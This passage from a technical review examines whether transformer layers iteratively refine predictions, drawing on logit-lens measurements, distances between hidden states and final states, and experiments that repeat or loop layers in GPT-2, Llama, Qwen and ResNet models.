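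In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) gave the largest GPT-2 the beginnings of 330 English idioms, instructed it to supply the last word, and applied the same readout, the logit lens, after every layer. The median loss on the correct word fell almost steadily with depth, both for idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. For the correct ones, layers 20 to 38 contributed most. The cosine similarity between the hidden state and the embedding of the most likely next token also rose with depth.

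The table shows the top word after some of the layers for four of the idioms on which the model was most confident.

| After layer | "great minds think" | "business as" | "every cloud has a silver" | "pie in the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | twice | well | fish | midst |
| 20 | twice | well | fish | midst |
| 21 | alike | usual | fish | pudding |
| 22 | twice | well | fish | midst |
| 23 | alike | usual | lining | pudding |
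| 30 | alike | usual | lining | pie |
| 38 | alike | usual | lining | sky |

Layer 22 undid all three changes that layer 21 had made, and layer 23 restored them. So a median over hundreds of prompts can fall almost steadily even when individual prompts show reversals.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that neighbouring layers in Llama make partly opposed updates. The same pattern appears in other language models, with an average cosine of about −0.2, so reversals between neighbouring layers may be common. The cancellation is fairly mild, since two equally long updates with that cosine have a combined length of 1.26 times that of one update, compared with 1.41 if they were at right angles. It also doesn't contradict the claim that the loss falls. When gradient descent moves along a narrow valley with slightly too long a step, it keeps crossing from one side to the other, so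 successive steps partly oppose each other while the loss still falls.

The loss can also fall just because the output distribution becomes flatter. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) points out that some changes to an overconfident model lower its perplexity only in this way, and the same could happen between the layers of GPT-2. Suppose an early state gives the correct word a probability of one in ten million, which is a loss of 16.1. If the next layer makes all 50,257 vocabulary items equally likely, the loss falls to 10.8, although the state no longer gives any information about the correct word.

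Sukthanker and Cameron correct for this by dividing the scores by a constant they fit separately for each modified model. Fitting a constant for each layer would improve the test by Brothers and colleagues in the same way. They call their study preliminary, and it covers only one model and one rather unusual task, so repeating it on ordinary text would also help.

Even if the loss falls reliably from layer to layer, that doesn't show how the layers reduce it. Before normalisation, the score for a word is the sum of contributions from the embedding and from each layer's update. If 48 layers each added some evidence for the correct word without using the current prediction, the loss would fall steadily, but no layer would be revising an estimate. In gradient descent, by contrast, each step depends on the remaining error. A direct test would be to push a hidden state towards a wrong word and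 see whether the next layers push it back.

### Do states get closer to their own final state?

Mudarisov and colleagues ask how specific a hidden state is to the text that produced it. As described earlier, they compared the hidden states of 1,024 texts with the final states of the same texts in six language models. They call another text's final state a "competitor" if it is closer to a text's current hidden state than that text's own final state is.

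After the first layer, hidden states were on average closer to their own text's final state than to the alternatives, by both cosine and Euclidean distance. But many individual alternatives were closer than the text's own final state. By Euclidean distance, five of the models had hundreds of these closer alternatives through much of their depth. The number generally fell with depth and had to reach zero at the end, where the hidden state is the text's own final state.

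The two kinds of distance can behave quite differently. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the direction of the states moved closer to that of their final states while the Euclidean distance hardly changed. If a state has s times the length of its final state, and c is the cosine between them, then

distance² / (final length)² = s² + 1 − 2sc

This equals 1 when s = 0.2 and c = 0.1, and also when s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, so a longer state can cancel out the benefit of a better direction.

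Mudarisov and colleagues also tracked which alternatives were competitors at each layer. New competitors appeared by cosine distance even at depths where the average number of competitors was falling, and this turnover was especially persistent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but few new competitors appeared by Euclidean distance over most of the depth.

New competitors rule out a straight path to the final state. Let y be the state's own final state and z an alternative, and define the margin of a state x as

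m(x) = x · (y / |y| − z / |z|)

The alternative is a competitor by cosine distance exactly when the margin m(x) is negative. If x moves in a straight line to y, the margin changes linearly and ends at |y| × (1 − cos(y, z)), which can't be negative. So once the margin is zero or positive, it stays that way, and an alternative that isn't a competitor can't become one. For Euclidean distance, the same argument works with |x − z|² − |x − y|², which is also linear in x because the |x|² terms cancel.

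The straight path that Jiang and colleagues assume in their theory therefore can't hold for the texts where new competitors appear. But refinement doesn't require a straight path. Suppose a text's own final state is (1, 0, 0) and an alternative is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A layer changes the state from (0.30, 0, 0.95) to (0.50, 0.50, 0.71). The cosine with the text's own final state rises from 0.30 to 0.50, so the layer makes clear progress. But the cosine with the alternative rises from 0.24 to 0.70, so the alternative becomes a competitor.

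### How much of the early preference comes from the input token?

The early preference remained in both of the earlier tests for the current token, but the token still matters a lot. Mudarisov and colleagues compared texts that end in the same token, using 40 texts for each of 50 common tokens. After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36.4% of the final states from other texts ending in the same token were closer by cosine to the hidden state than its own final state was, compared with 5.8% of those from texts ending in other tokens. In Gemma-7B, the figures were 25.3% and 5.9%.

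When they removed the direction of the current token's embedding, the preference remained in all six models when measured by cosine distance. When measured by Euclidean distance, it disappeared at the first layer in three models and returned at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. Euclidean distance therefore gives weaker evidence that context contributes from the first layer.

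Neither test deals with the more general problem that a state shares all its updates so far with its own final state. Mudarisov and colleagues give a formula for the share of alternatives that are competitors when those alternatives point in random directions:

share ≈ 1 − Φ(√D × a)

Here D is the number of dimensions, a is the state's cosine with its own final state, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. Suppose every update is at right angles to everything before it, so no layer's update is directed at a particular target. If the final state is 50 times as long as the state after the first layer, a = 0.02 at that layer. With 4,096 dimensions, about 100 of the 1,023 alternatives (10%) would be competitors. Once the state reaches a twentieth of its final length, a = 0.05 and the expected number of competitors is below one.

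Updates without a target would therefore also produce an early average preference and a falling number of competitors. Some new competitors would also appear, because each update randomly changes the cosines with the other final states. To show that real layers do more than this, researchers would have to repeat the measurement using updates of the same lengths in random directions.

The cosine distance between final states is also only loosely related to the difference between the model's predictions. Across pairs of texts, its correlation with the KL divergence of the predictions ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so distance accounts for only about 6 to 40% of the variation. These numbers are hard to check because the project materials include the figures but not the code or the hidden states.

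### What happens when a model runs its layers again?

If a layer moves any nearby hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss, running it again should lower the loss further. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by running the last block of their trained 110-layer ResNet 20 extra times. The vectors grew out of control until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose. Accuracy on borderline test images improved from 43% to 53%, a gain of only about five images, since there were 51 on average.

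They also trained ResNets that share one set of weights among the later blocks of each stage. This went badly until they gave each repetition its own normalisation. The 110-layer version then had a test error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for an ordinary 110-layer network with three times as many. The later blocks therefore do similar enough work to share most of their weights, but separate weights still lower the error.

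Simply repeating layers usually makes language models worse. Lys and colleagues got small gains by averaging the repeated states with the original one. The largest gain was on school maths problems, where the smaller Gemma 2 model improved from 25.0% to 26.4%, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points. The best layers to repeat were roughly 40 to 60% of the way through each model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why plain repetition fails by treating a layer as one step in solving a differential equation. If F(x) is the update that a group of layers adds to the state x, then x + F(x) is one step of size 1 along the path defined by

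dx/dt = F(x)

Running the group K times goes to time K, although the later layers expect the state at time 1. Chen and colleagues therefore take K steps of size 1/K,

x → x + F(x) / K

and mix the result with the original output. Without any training, this raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Most of the 45 combinations of model and test that they tried improved or hardly changed.

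The effect of repeating layers depends on which ones are repeated. In a 28-layer Qwen3 model, repeating four middle layers raised the average over 16 tests by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7. This fits the idea that refinement is strongest in the middle of the network, but the gain is small.

The gains don't show that layers approximate a smooth path, because training fits the later layers to the result of one full step. Suppose a layer cancels its input, so F(x) = −x. One full step gives 0, two half steps leave 25% of x, eight one-eighth steps leave 34%, and ever finer steps approach 37%. Finer steps follow the smooth path more closely, but they move the result further from the 0 that the next layer was trained on. Something similar happened in a small network that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration. Its error was 0.015 normally,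 2.88 when they ran the middle part twice, and 0.36 when they ran it twice with half steps, which is still 24 times the normal error.

Sukthanker and Cameron tested whether repetition is worth the extra computation. The loops they added to Qwen models increased the computation per token by about 25%. For the loops that needed training, they compared each model with a copy that had the same training but no loop. The table gives accuracy on maths problems (for the last three models, the average of two tests).

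| Model | Training with the loop | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | None | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | None | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Short fine-tuning | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Short fine-tuning | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Short fine-tuning | 86.5 | 85.9 |

Only the difference for the smallest model was statistically significant. It arose partly because the looped model more often finished its answer before running out of tokens. When Sukthanker and Cameron made both versions stop reasoning in time to write an answer, and let the model without the loop use the same total computing, the looped model still scored higher, at 57.3% to 54.8%. The larger models had room to improve on harder tests, but loops didn't help them there either.

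The small cosines in Pythia may help explain these results. If well under 1% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient, running the layer again mostly repeats the rest of the update, which the later layers were trained to receive only once. Smaller steps limit both this disturbance and the gain.

Transformers can learn to benefit from repeating their layers, however. Sukthanker and Cameron cite models that looped their layers throughout pretraining, on 0.8 to 7.7 trillion tokens. These models improve with extra passes within the range of depths they trained on. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce layers that a model can simply run again.
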